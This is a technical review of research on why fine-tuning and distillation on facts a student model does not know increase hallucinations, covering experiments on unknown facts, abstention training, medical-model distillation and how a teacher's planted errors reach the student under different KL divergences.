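The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when it could reproduce most of the known training facts but only a few of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it could reproduce all of them, but its accuracy on new questions had fallen. With half the facts unknown, it fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%.

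Removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference to a model that stopped early, but it clearly helped one that trained for 50 epochs. So the unknown facts did their damage when the model finally learned them. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of the whole training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the same fraction for unknown facts. Raising $u$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score by about 4 points, close to the fall above. Learning unknown facts also hurt performance on kinds of question that were absent from the training data, though there the coefficient on $u$ was only −3.0. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make a model answer wrongly about who founded a company.

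Training on one category at a time shows which knowledge suffers. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training facts | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, stopped early | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
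| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model failed nearly half of the questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt. The best training data were facts it sometimes got right, rather than those it always got right. Training on them improved its recall of other such facts, which is consistent with the Berkeley finding that 6,000 targeted examples could raise a score without supplying the answers.

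Stopping early takes little effort and prevented most of the loss, though not all. Even at its best point, the model trained only on unknown facts scored 6 points lower than the one trained on half-known facts. Early stopping also gets harder when a developer trains on many tasks at once, because performance on each may peak at a different time.

Gekhman and colleagues measured the model's loss of knowledge it used to have, so their results don't quite test what Schulman proposed. The model had to answer every question, so nobody could see whether it had become more likely to guess when it should have declined.

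### What a model answers when it has no answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to the guessing hypothesis. They reasoned that a model which cannot connect a question to its answer can still lower its loss by learning which answers usually go with questions of that sort. For the set $U$ of unfamiliar training examples with answers $y_i$, the best guess that ignores the question is

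$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} -\log P(y_i)$$

and the solution is to give each answer the probability equal to its frequency in $U$. Suppose 40% of the unfamiliar drugs in a training set have a dose of 10 milligrams, 30% have 50 and 30% have 100. A student that can't tell these drugs apart does best by giving those three figures probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Asked later about another drug it has never met, it will most often say 10 milligrams.

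Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, whose questions have four options, A to D. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. Guessing between B and C gives a loss of ln 2 (0.69) per unfamiliar question, compared with ln 4 (1.39) for guessing among all four letters. The fine-tuned model still tended to predict the correct letter on familiar test questions. The less familiar the question, the closer its predictions came to an even split between B and C. When the training answers to unfamiliar questions covered all four letters, the model's predictions moved towards an even split among all four.

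Using TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The trained model gave that response more often as test questions became less familiar, whereas a model trained on the true answers gave wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. As a control, they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and the resulting model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The labels therefore have to go on the questions that the particular student cannot answer.

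For this reason, training on an honest teacher's answers may not make the student honest. In the example of 1,000 drug questions, a teacher that always admitted when it didn't know would say "I don't know" to 100. The student would still train on 300 confident answers to questions it can't answer, and by Kang and colleagues' account those would help determine how it responds to questions about the next unfamiliar drug.

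In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee (2024) found that a small model trained on a larger model's data gave more wrong answers to new questions than models trained on data the small model had written. This supports the hypothesis, but text from a larger model can differ in more than its facts, so the result does not show that the knowledge mismatch itself caused the extra errors.

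### Guessing or forgetting

Later experiments have reproduced the loss of old knowledge but cast doubt on Gekhman and colleagues' explanation that the model learns a habit of answering without grounds. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), using Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 8 billion parameters. When half the training facts were unknown to the model, its accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points, whereas it stayed at about 96% when all the training facts were known.

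They then taught the smallest model invented places. Some had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Each came with a country to memorise. If training on unknown answers simply taught a habit of guessing, both kinds of name should do similar harm. Learning a million places with realistic names cost 39 points of accuracy on real places. Learning a million codes cost at most 4. With 10,000 places, and names made partly of code, the loss grew steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented names and of real cities:

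| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Partly code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite what the model knows about names it represents similarly. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the similarity between its representations of the two names. The codes aren't a perfect control, since a model might learn to guess only about things with code-like names. Still, a habit of guessing does not easily explain why the effect increases steadily with similarity.

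If they are right, drug names look vulnerable. Atenolol, bisoprolol and metoprolol share an ending because they belong to one class of heart drug, but their doses differ. Teaching a student about an unfamiliar drug in the class might disturb what it knows about the common ones, though these experiments used places, not medicines.

This does not refute Kang and colleagues, who studied questions the model had never been able to answer. Training on entirely true data can make a student forget some of what it knew and also learn a default answer for what it didn't know.

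Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the way unknown facts are distributed across kinds of question matters as well as their number. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught some of these biographies to Qwen2.5-1.5B in advance. When they then fine-tuned it on four kinds of question and all the facts of one kind were new, accuracy on that kind fell by more than half. Accuracy declined gradually at first if the mixture still included familiar facts of the same kind, but without them even a small number of new facts reduced it severely.

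This happened after only three epochs, so a short training run does not reliably prevent it. A medical dataset could easily have the same gap, for example if it covers adult doses, most of which the student knows, and children's doses, none of which it knows.

Dang and colleagues trace the damage to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier words in a text. After training on new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the wording around it, so errors spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. Tasks phrased almost like the training task lost 17 to 19 points, while tasks phrased differently lost about 6, whether or not they had the same meaning.

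### Long answers and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from one-line answers, while a chatbot's reply may contain a dozen facts, some known to the student and some not. In the test closest to that case, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 of Alpaca's examples. Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on separate factual questions from 82.0% to 79.5%. The loss was small, perhaps because much of Alpaca's data contains few facts the model lacked. The best accuracy in any of their runs was 86.9%, so standard fine-tuning also missed a possible improvement.

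Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on full human-written biographies and plot summaries. The model got 47% of its facts right in biographies and 45% in plot summaries. It wrote as much detail about an obscure film as about a famous one, but invented more of it. The guessing hypothesis predicts this for long answers, but the result doesn't show that the training data caused the errors, because there was no comparison model trained only on familiar facts.

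Dang and colleagues report confirming their main findings on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. The strongest models of late 2026 are far larger and know far more, so a given dataset will contain fewer facts that are new to them. The number of new facts depends on the gap in knowledge between teacher and student. If the student in the example already knew 880 of the teacher's 900 true answers, only 20 would be new to it. But the gap is wide when developers distil into a small model for a narrow field.

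Fine-tuning is still not a good way to close gaps in the student's knowledge. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 80% on questions similar to the training data, but the fine-tuned model recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

### Testing the student before training it

A developer can ask the base model each question first and drop from the training data any answer it never produces. Gekhman and colleagues' procedure takes 170 short answers per question, or 170,000 for the 1,000 drug questions and nearly 9 million for a dataset the size of Alpaca's. They found that using fewer prompts made the sorting less accurate. Long answers take more work, since someone has to split them into separate facts and test each one. The student also learns nothing about the 400 dropped drugs.

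For developers who want only the chatbot's manner, Kaplan and colleagues offer a method that needs less compute. They updated only the model's attention layers and froze the rest. The model learned to answer in the right form but learned only 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on old facts was 93%, compared with 78% after ordinary training.

For developers who do want the new facts, they trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and continued on the full data with a penalty for drifting away from the copy:

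$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{frozen}} \,\|\, p_S)$$

The model learned the new facts almost as well as before, and its loss of old facts fell from 15 points to about 2. Both methods also worked on Alpaca's data. The AlpacaEval score here is the share of comparisons in which an automatic judge preferred the model's answers.

| Training on Alpaca's data | AlpacaEval | Accuracy on facts |
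|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Penalty for drifting from a frozen copy | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Changing the order of the data also helps. Dang and colleagues saved some known facts for the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in at random worked less well.

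All of these methods protect what the student knows. They don't teach it what to do about a drug it has never heard of.

### Training the student to say it does not know

Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions and changing their answers to "I don't know". They reported how many test questions the model answered and how many of those answers were right, which gives the following shares of all questions:

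| Answer given for unknown training facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer, stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer, 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know", 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

When training stopped early, wrong answers fell by more than half, but right answers also fell by about 7 points. That exchange is well worth making for questions about drug doses, but may not be for a quiz app. Long training also did much less harm than before, probably because the model no longer had to memorise thousands of unfamiliar facts.

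The developer still has to test the student first, because the labels must match the gaps in its knowledge. The labels also go out of date, since a new base model will have different gaps. Abstention training also affects the rest of a model's behaviour. *Know the Unknown* (2024) found that models tuned to put uncertainty first failed to follow essential instructions.

If a student model replies only "I don't know" to a question that calls for a long answer, it withholds everything it does know. When asked about a drug, for example, it should give the use and side effects and say that it is unsure of the dose. *LoGU* (2024) notes that earlier methods for teaching models to express uncertainty concentrated on short answers, and aims to have the model express doubt only about the parts it is unsure of. Writing such training examples by hand is expensive, because each has to leave out exactly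 what one particular student doesn't know.

Reinforcement learning avoids the need to write them. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a right answer scored 2 points, a wrong one lost 3 and abstaining scored 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ scores $2p - 3(1-p)$ points on average when it answers, so answering is better than abstaining only when $p$ is above 0.6. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing was never worse than abstaining, and the model guessed.

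For biographies and plots, the experiments needed a reward model to score the facts. This model, built on Llama 2 7B, could be misled by unfamiliar facts in its training data, as a student can. One version was trained on GPT-3.5's answers, which an automatic fact-checker had scored. Many of these answers contained true details that the reward model could not recognise, so it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. Another version was trained on Llama 2's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims were usually false.

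| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Rewards learned from GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Rewards learned from Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

The last model reached these figures by producing far fewer false facts than the fine-tuned one and at least as many true ones.

### Using the teacher's probabilities

Training on the teacher's probabilities, often called soft labels, should make a student less certain where the teacher is uncertain, but not where only the student lacks the knowledge. For one of the 100 drugs the teacher gets wrong, the teacher might give a probability of 0.40 to the false dose and 0.35 to the true one. The written answer would teach only the false dose, while the soft label would also convey the teacher's uncertainty and some of the truth. For one of the 300 drugs that only the teacher knows,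 it may give 0.97 to the right dose. The soft label is then almost identical to the written answer, and the student learns to be certain of something it can't support.

Adding the teacher's probabilities to ordinary fine-tuning has shown only a small benefit. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on students from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families by checking whether their news summaries stuck to the article. The largest improvement on either of the two measures of faithfulness was 2.4 points, many gains were within one standard deviation, and one of the measures sometimes fell. The largest gain was for the Llama 2 student, which had also trained on text its teacher wrote, so the probabilities may not explain all of it. Summaries also test whether a model sticks to a source in front of it, which is a different skill from recalling a fact such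 as a dose.

A teacher can also be overconfident. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students had answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterwards. In one of three recurring failures, students confidently invented answers, mostly to factual questions. The paper attributes this to overconfidence that the teachers had picked up from reward-based training.

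The choice of divergence matters more when the aim is to teach the student missing facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a Qwen3-4B student had to recall a series of numbers that its teacher knew. When trained with reverse KL, the student wrote every step in the correct format but got most of the numbers wrong, such as 0135 instead of 8135. It gave the correct numbers when trained with forward KL from the same teacher.

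## Medical models compared with their teachers, question by question

Most of the evidence on unfamiliar facts comes from short trivia questions and invented places. Two 2026 studies tested medical models by comparing student, base model and teacher on questions with known answers. This can reveal copied errors, which preference votes like those on HuatuoGPT don't show. One found that small models picked up their teachers' wrong answers. The other found that a student made false statements far more often than its teacher.

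### Five specialists and one small student

In *HuluOPD*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions about medical images. Each of their five teachers handled one kind of image: ultrasound, pathology slides, dental images, photographs of the back of the eye, or optical coherence tomography (cross-sectional scans of the retina). The teachers had 8 to 9 billion parameters each. The students were HuluMed-4B, a medical model about half that size, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, a general model about a tenth that size.

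These teachers were specialists, not general chatbots, but their students depended on them just as heavily. Each student trained in two stages, neither of which used the correct answers. It first trained on 80,000 answers the teachers had written, mainly to learn the format. It then went through on-policy distillation with forward KL on 344,000 questions, and a program sent each of its answers to the teacher for that kind of image.

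HuluMed-4B's average score rose from 58.3% to 72.9% and Qwen3.5-0.8B's from 53.6% to 68.9%, while the teachers averaged 77.7%. To see what determined the gain, the researchers took 87 source datasets with at least 100 test questions each and fitted a line through the origin:

$$\text{student's gain} \approx b \times (\text{teacher's score} - \text{base model's score})$$

The slope $b$ was about 0.7 for HuluMed-4B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-0.8B. If a teacher scores 80% and both base models score 50%, the students should score about 71% and 68%. The students did not improve where the teacher had no lead over the base model.

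The slope is an average over very different cases. On one set of retinal scans, the teacher led HuluMed-4B by 23 points and the student gained 21, but on the pathology test PathMMU, it led by 15 and the student gained only 2. Noise also inflates the slope a little, because if the base model scores 3 points too low on a dataset by chance, both the gain and the lead look 3 points larger than they are.

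### Where the teachers were wrong

The teachers answered 97,001 test questions correctly and 27,348 incorrectly. One can estimate the students' accuracy on each group from the published averages and error shares:

| Student | Teacher right, before | Teacher right, after | Teacher wrong, before | Teacher wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuluMed-4B | 67% | 87% | 28% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 61% | 83% | 26% | 18% |

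The students became less accurate on questions their teachers got wrong. Zhang and colleagues put this drop in accuracy at about a third of the gain on the other questions. There were also far fewer of these questions, so the students gained roughly ten times as many correct answers as they lost.

A student's choice of wrong answer is better evidence of copying than a drop in accuracy, since a student can get worse without copying its teacher's errors. On questions that both teacher and student got wrong, HuluMed-4B chose the teacher's wrong option 72% of the time, up from 55% before training. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the figure rose from 44% to 65%. Sampling error is negligible, with about 20,000 such questions per student, but each student was trained only once, so the results don't show how much these figures vary between runs.

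### How often two wrong answers agree anyway

If a question has $k$ options and two models each pick a wrong one at random, they agree with probability

$$\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The expected agreement between two wrong answers is a quarter for questions with five options and a third for those with four. It is 1 for yes/no questions, because two wrong answers must be the same. For a test that mixes these formats, the expected agreement is the average over the questions both models got wrong. If 30% of those are yes/no questions and the rest have four options, it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/3, or 53%. Some of the HuluOPD tests contain yes/no questions, and any included in the count would raise the figures both before and after training.

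Real models agree much more often than this formula predicts, even when neither has learned from the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against a third by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Models learn from similar text, and some wrong options are more plausible than others.

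An agreement rate of 72% would therefore mean little by itself. The student's own rate before training is a much better baseline than chance, and the rates rose by 17 and 21 points from that baseline. Part of the rise could still be due to both students becoming much more accurate, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to agree more in their errors, even when they come from different companies.

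Training a second student from the same starting point without the teacher would show whether the first student's errors came from its teacher. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) used this control in particle physics, where small networks learn to recognise the sprays of particles that top quarks leave behind. In all 30 pairings of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than the same student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a spray from another source, a student was more likely to mistake it for a top-quark spray if its own teacher had done so, which general improvement can't easily explain.

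Comparison with a student that never learned from the teachers matters even when there are two of them. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports that such a student still resembled one teacher more than the other, with correlations of 0.749 and 0.707. Without that student, the researchers would have attributed the resemblance to distillation.

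### Why a growing share of shared errors is weaker evidence

Zhang and colleagues also report that 64% of HuluMed-4B's errors after training were on questions its teacher got wrong, compared with 38% before. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the share rose from 35% to 58%. The share would rise even if a student learned only its teacher's correct answers, because it would then make fewer errors on questions the teacher got right. The increases may therefore reflect copied errors, but they don't prove it.

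Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The teacher gets 250 wrong and the student gets 500 wrong, with 190 errors on the same questions. Training then corrects 200 of the student's errors on questions the teacher gets right, and changes nothing else:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Student's errors | 500 | 300 |
| Errors on questions the teacher also gets wrong | 190 | 190 |
| Share of the student's errors that are shared | 38% | 63% |
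| Error consistency | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of the teacher's errors that are shared | 76% | 76% |

The student has copied nothing, yet the share rises by 25 points. Error consistency, a standard measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe and extend, more than doubles. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_S a_T + (1-a_S)(1-a_T)$$

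where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the fraction of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $a_S$ and $a_T$ are their accuracies. Before training, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.63 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.50. Afterwards they are 0.83 and 0.60. The formula corrects for the agreement that two accurate models would reach by chance. But a student that learns from a teacher improves on exactly the questions the teacher gets right, and the correction doesn't allow for that.

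Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, avoids this by comparing the probabilities the models give to each option. CAPA would still rise in the example, because it too counts the questions that both models answer correctly.

In HuluOPD, the share of HuluMed-4B's errors that were on questions its teacher also got wrong rose from 38% to about 64%, mostly because the model made fewer errors on questions its teacher got right. The published figures imply that those errors fell from about 32,000 to 12,000, while shared errors rose only from about 19,700 to 21,600. If shared errors had stayed at 19,700, the share would still have risen to about 62%, so their increase accounts for only about 2 of the 26 points.

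Zhang and colleagues conclude from the larger share of errors that students have in common with their teachers that the teachers are now the students' main limit, and that stronger teachers should produce stronger students. The second claim fits the relation between the students' gains and their teachers' lead. The share of common errors adds little support for it, because some questions are probably too hard for any model of this size, so student and teacher would both get them wrong whichever teacher was used.

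### A student with better answers and worse reasoning

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, checked the reasoning a student model wrote before its answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's worked solutions to medical licensing questions from MedQA. They split solutions from DeepSeek and from Qwen before and after fine-tuning into short pieces, and had another language model, Kimi-K2.6, judge whether each piece contained a factual error. Pieces that Kimi labelled uncertain don't count towards the error rates.

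One of Jiang and colleagues' tests used 298 five-option questions from MedBullets, a set of practice questions for the later stages of the American licensing exam. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024), the questions require clinical reasoning as well as textbook knowledge.

| | Correct answers | Segments judged correct | Segments judged wrong | Share wrong |
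|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 76.5% | 519 | 412 | 44.3% |
| Base model | 53.4% | 587 | 1,112 | 65.5% |
| Student | 57.4% | 314 | 1,137 | 78.4% |

The teacher's reasoning had fewer errors than the base model's, so copying it faithfully, mistakes included, would have lowered the student's error rate. The student's error rate rose instead, and copying can't explain the increase.

The error rate rose mainly because the student wrote almost 50% fewer correct segments than the base model. It wrote only 25 more false ones. On the main MedQA test of 1,273 questions, correct segments fell from 7,081 to 4,058, but false ones also rose considerably, from 3,117 to 4,113. This raised the error rate from 30.6% to 50.3%. The teacher's error rate was 17.3%.

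The gain in accuracy on MedBullets is only 12 questions and could be luck. The gain on MedQA is clearer. The student's most common answer over 64 attempts was right on 84.4% of questions, compared with 74.7% for the base model. Most of the improvement came from answers the base model already gave in some of its attempts. Where the right option had been its second most common answer, training moved it into first place on 123 of 196 questions. Where the base model had never produced the right option in 64 attempts, training helped on 7 of 48. A small shift in probability is enough to change which of four or five options a model picks, but writing out a solution requires separate facts for each sentence.

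### Whether the judge was reacting to the prose

The student wrote smoother prose than the base model, which often used numbered lists, so style might have biased the judge against the student. The main prompt told Kimi to ignore tone and fluency. Kimi also rewrote the base model's steps as fluent prose and the student's as a numbered outline, then judged them again. The error rate was 26.1% for the base model and 47.7% for the student, so swapping the styles did not close the gap. This check is limited because Kimi did the rewriting, checked that the meaning was unchanged and gave the verdicts.

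In another control, the researchers hid the correct answer from Kimi, and the error rates were 28.8% for the base model and 46.2% for the student. Cutting every solution into sentences or into fixed numbers of words raised all the rates but left a gap of 13 to 15 points per question between the two models. On the 784 questions where both solutions ended in the right answer, 22.1% of the base model's steps and 37.5% of the student's were wrong. Keeping only solutions with correct answers, a common way to clean training data, would therefore leave in many false statements.

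Hiding the answer from Kimi weakened one of the more striking results. The error rate for steps that weighed possible diagnoses rose from 31.1% to 61.8% when the answer was visible, but only from 33.2% to 43.3% when it was hidden, a rise that could be due to chance. Kimi had apparently been marking some reasonable suspicions as errors because the visible answer showed they were wrong.

Two other judges agreed on the direction but not on the size:

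| Judge | Teacher | Base model | Student | Steps left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.3% | 30.6% | 50.3% | About 9% |
| GLM-4-32B | 6.9% | 9.7% | 17.3% | Over 60% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 12.7% | 18.2% | 26.0% | Over 65% |

If every undecided step counts as correct, the gap between student and base model is still 18 points for Kimi, but it shrinks to 1.6 for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan. The size of the effect therefore depends almost entirely on Kimi. Doctors might not have agreed more closely, since *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports that on complex medical reasoning, models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

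A clinician then checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them, and marked 2.4% of the teacher's steps as wrong, 27.4% of the base model's and 40.7% of the student's. If the steps were divided evenly among the three models, the 13-point gap between student and base model has a standard error of at least 9 points, so it could be chance, but the 38-point gap between student and teacher is too large for that. The check therefore confirms that the student made many errors its teacher would not have made, but the claim that training increased the error rate depends mainly on Kimi.

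The student made more errors than the base model but used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often, so its wording didn't warn readers of the higher error rate. Within each model, though, cautiously worded steps were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than other steps.

### Where the effect appeared and where it didn't

Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other tests and students. The first row below shows the student trained on MedQA and tested on another medical exam. In the other rows, each student trained on solutions for the test named in that row. Accuracy is for a single answer.

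| Student and test | Accuracy | Steps judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA (medicine) | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral 7B, MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |
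| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |

Training did less harm to the larger Qwen students, which fits the guessing hypothesis, since they had presumably already learned more of the facts in the teacher's solutions. A weaker teacher also did less harm. The 8-billion-parameter student's error rate on MedQA was 41.1% after training on solutions by Qwen3-14B, compared with 50.3% with the stronger teacher. But Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the student, so its wording may also have been closer to the student's own.

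Mistral 7B is the exception among the medical results. It started with more than half its steps wrong, so the teacher's solutions had more room to help. In school science, the base model already got nearly everything right, and the reasoning was short. The GSM8K result looks similar to the medical one but smaller. However, the teacher's error rate on GSM8K, 8.8%, was higher than the base model's, so some of the increase could come from copying the teacher's errors.

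### Telling copied from induced errors in a domain model

Neither study looked for both kinds of error with all the controls it would need, but a developer can combine their methods. Take a model trained on a chatbot's answers about drug doses, and 1,000 test questions whose answers a pharmacist has checked. The developer records the answers of the base model, the teacher and the student. A control student, trained from the same base on the same questions but with another teacher's answers, shows which errors belong to this particular teacher. Some invented results:

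| | Base model | Control student | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the teacher's exact wrong answer (200 questions the teacher got wrong) | 60 | 70 | 110 |
| Wrong answer (600 questions the teacher and base model got right) | 20 on a second attempt | 45 | 50 |
| Wrong answer (150 questions the teacher got right and the base model declined) | 0 | 90 | 100 |

The first row measures copying. The student repeats 110 of the teacher's errors, but the control repeats 70 without having seen them, which suggests that about 40 were copied from this teacher. Correcting the student's other mistakes can't raise the count, because it is out of the teacher's errors rather than the student's. The estimate of 40 may be too low, since two chatbots often make the same mistake and the control may have learned it from the other one. Answers written by experts would make a better control where the developer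 can afford them.

The second row counts questions the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls negative flips. Training accounts for about 30 of the 50, because a model that answers with some randomness would get a few of these wrong on a second attempt even without further training. The third row counts confident answers given in place of honest refusals. Both students do about equally badly in these two rows, so a different teacher would hardly help. Removing answers the base model doesn't know from the training data, or training the model to say it doesn't know them, would probably help.

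For a negative flip in a longer answer, the developer can also give the teacher the beginning of the student's answer to continue. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, teachers tested this way still reached the right answer 89% to 95% of the time. The teacher could recover from what the student had written, so the failure came from how the student continued.

Long answers need a further check because a correct final dose can follow from false reasoning. An expert marks the false statements in a sample of answers, and the developer searches the training data for each one. A false statement that the teacher also wrote is probably copied, unless the base model already made it. One that appears in neither the training data nor the base model's answers is probably induced. Reporting the number of true and false statements per answer alongside the error rate helps explain why the rate changed. On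 MedBullets, it rose mainly because the answers contained fewer true statements.

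## Planted errors: tests of when a teacher's mistake reaches the student

The small medical models in HuluOPD picked up some of their teachers' wrong answers and not others, but the study could not show why. Planting an error makes this easier to investigate. Researchers give the teacher a mistake that it makes at a known rate, choose a student that almost never makes it, and vary only the training method. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and is corrected using the teacher's probabilities. In short training runs, whether a rare mistake reached the student depended largely on the direction of the KL divergence.

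### A list that stops one item early

The models had to score eight items, such as eight products for a shopping query, and return a list with every item's ID and score in the original order. To plant the error, the researchers cut the last item from each training list with probability 0.2 and fine-tuned the teachers on the result. These teachers stopped after seven items in 19% to 22% of their answers. The students had learned the task from complete lists and stopped early at most once in 808 answers. A model makes this mistake in a single decision, when it closes the list after the seventh item instead of continuing it.

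Each run lasted 42 steps, and the student wrote 128 answers at each step. The researchers compared two training signals on this text. With reverse KL, each token $y_t$ that the student writes earns a credit of

$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t) - \log p_S(y_t)$$

so training makes a token more likely if the teacher finds it likelier than the student does. With forward KL, the teacher picks its own token at every position in the student's text, and the student trains on that token with the supervised loss. For comparison, other students trained on whole answers written by the teacher. The last three columns give the increase in the share of lists that stopped early, in percentage points.

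| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Teacher's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, 4B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 9B | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 9B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 9B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

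The students in the last column started from an earlier version of the model and trained for 71 steps, so they give only a rough comparison. In a matched test, Qwen3 students trained on the teacher's text for 42 steps, with the same starting point and learning rate as the reverse-KL students. Their error rate rose by 10.1 points, so 42 steps were enough for them to learn the mistake.

Raising the teacher's error rate did not change the result for reverse KL. When the teacher stopped early in 78% of its answers, students trained with reverse KL never did so, while those trained with forward KL did so in 63% of theirs. The results were the same for a different planted error, in which the teacher repeated one item's ID.

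### Why reverse KL barely moves a rare mistake

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive how each divergence changes these scores. For a token $v$, forward KL moves the logit in proportion to

$$p_T(v) - p_S(v)$$

and reverse KL in proportion to

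$$p_S(v)\left[\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} + \mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)\right]$$

The forward expression is the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The reverse expression has the student's probability as a factor, because reverse KL averages over what the student writes. If the student never writes a token, that factor is zero, and training does not pull the student towards the teacher on that token, however often the teacher writes it.

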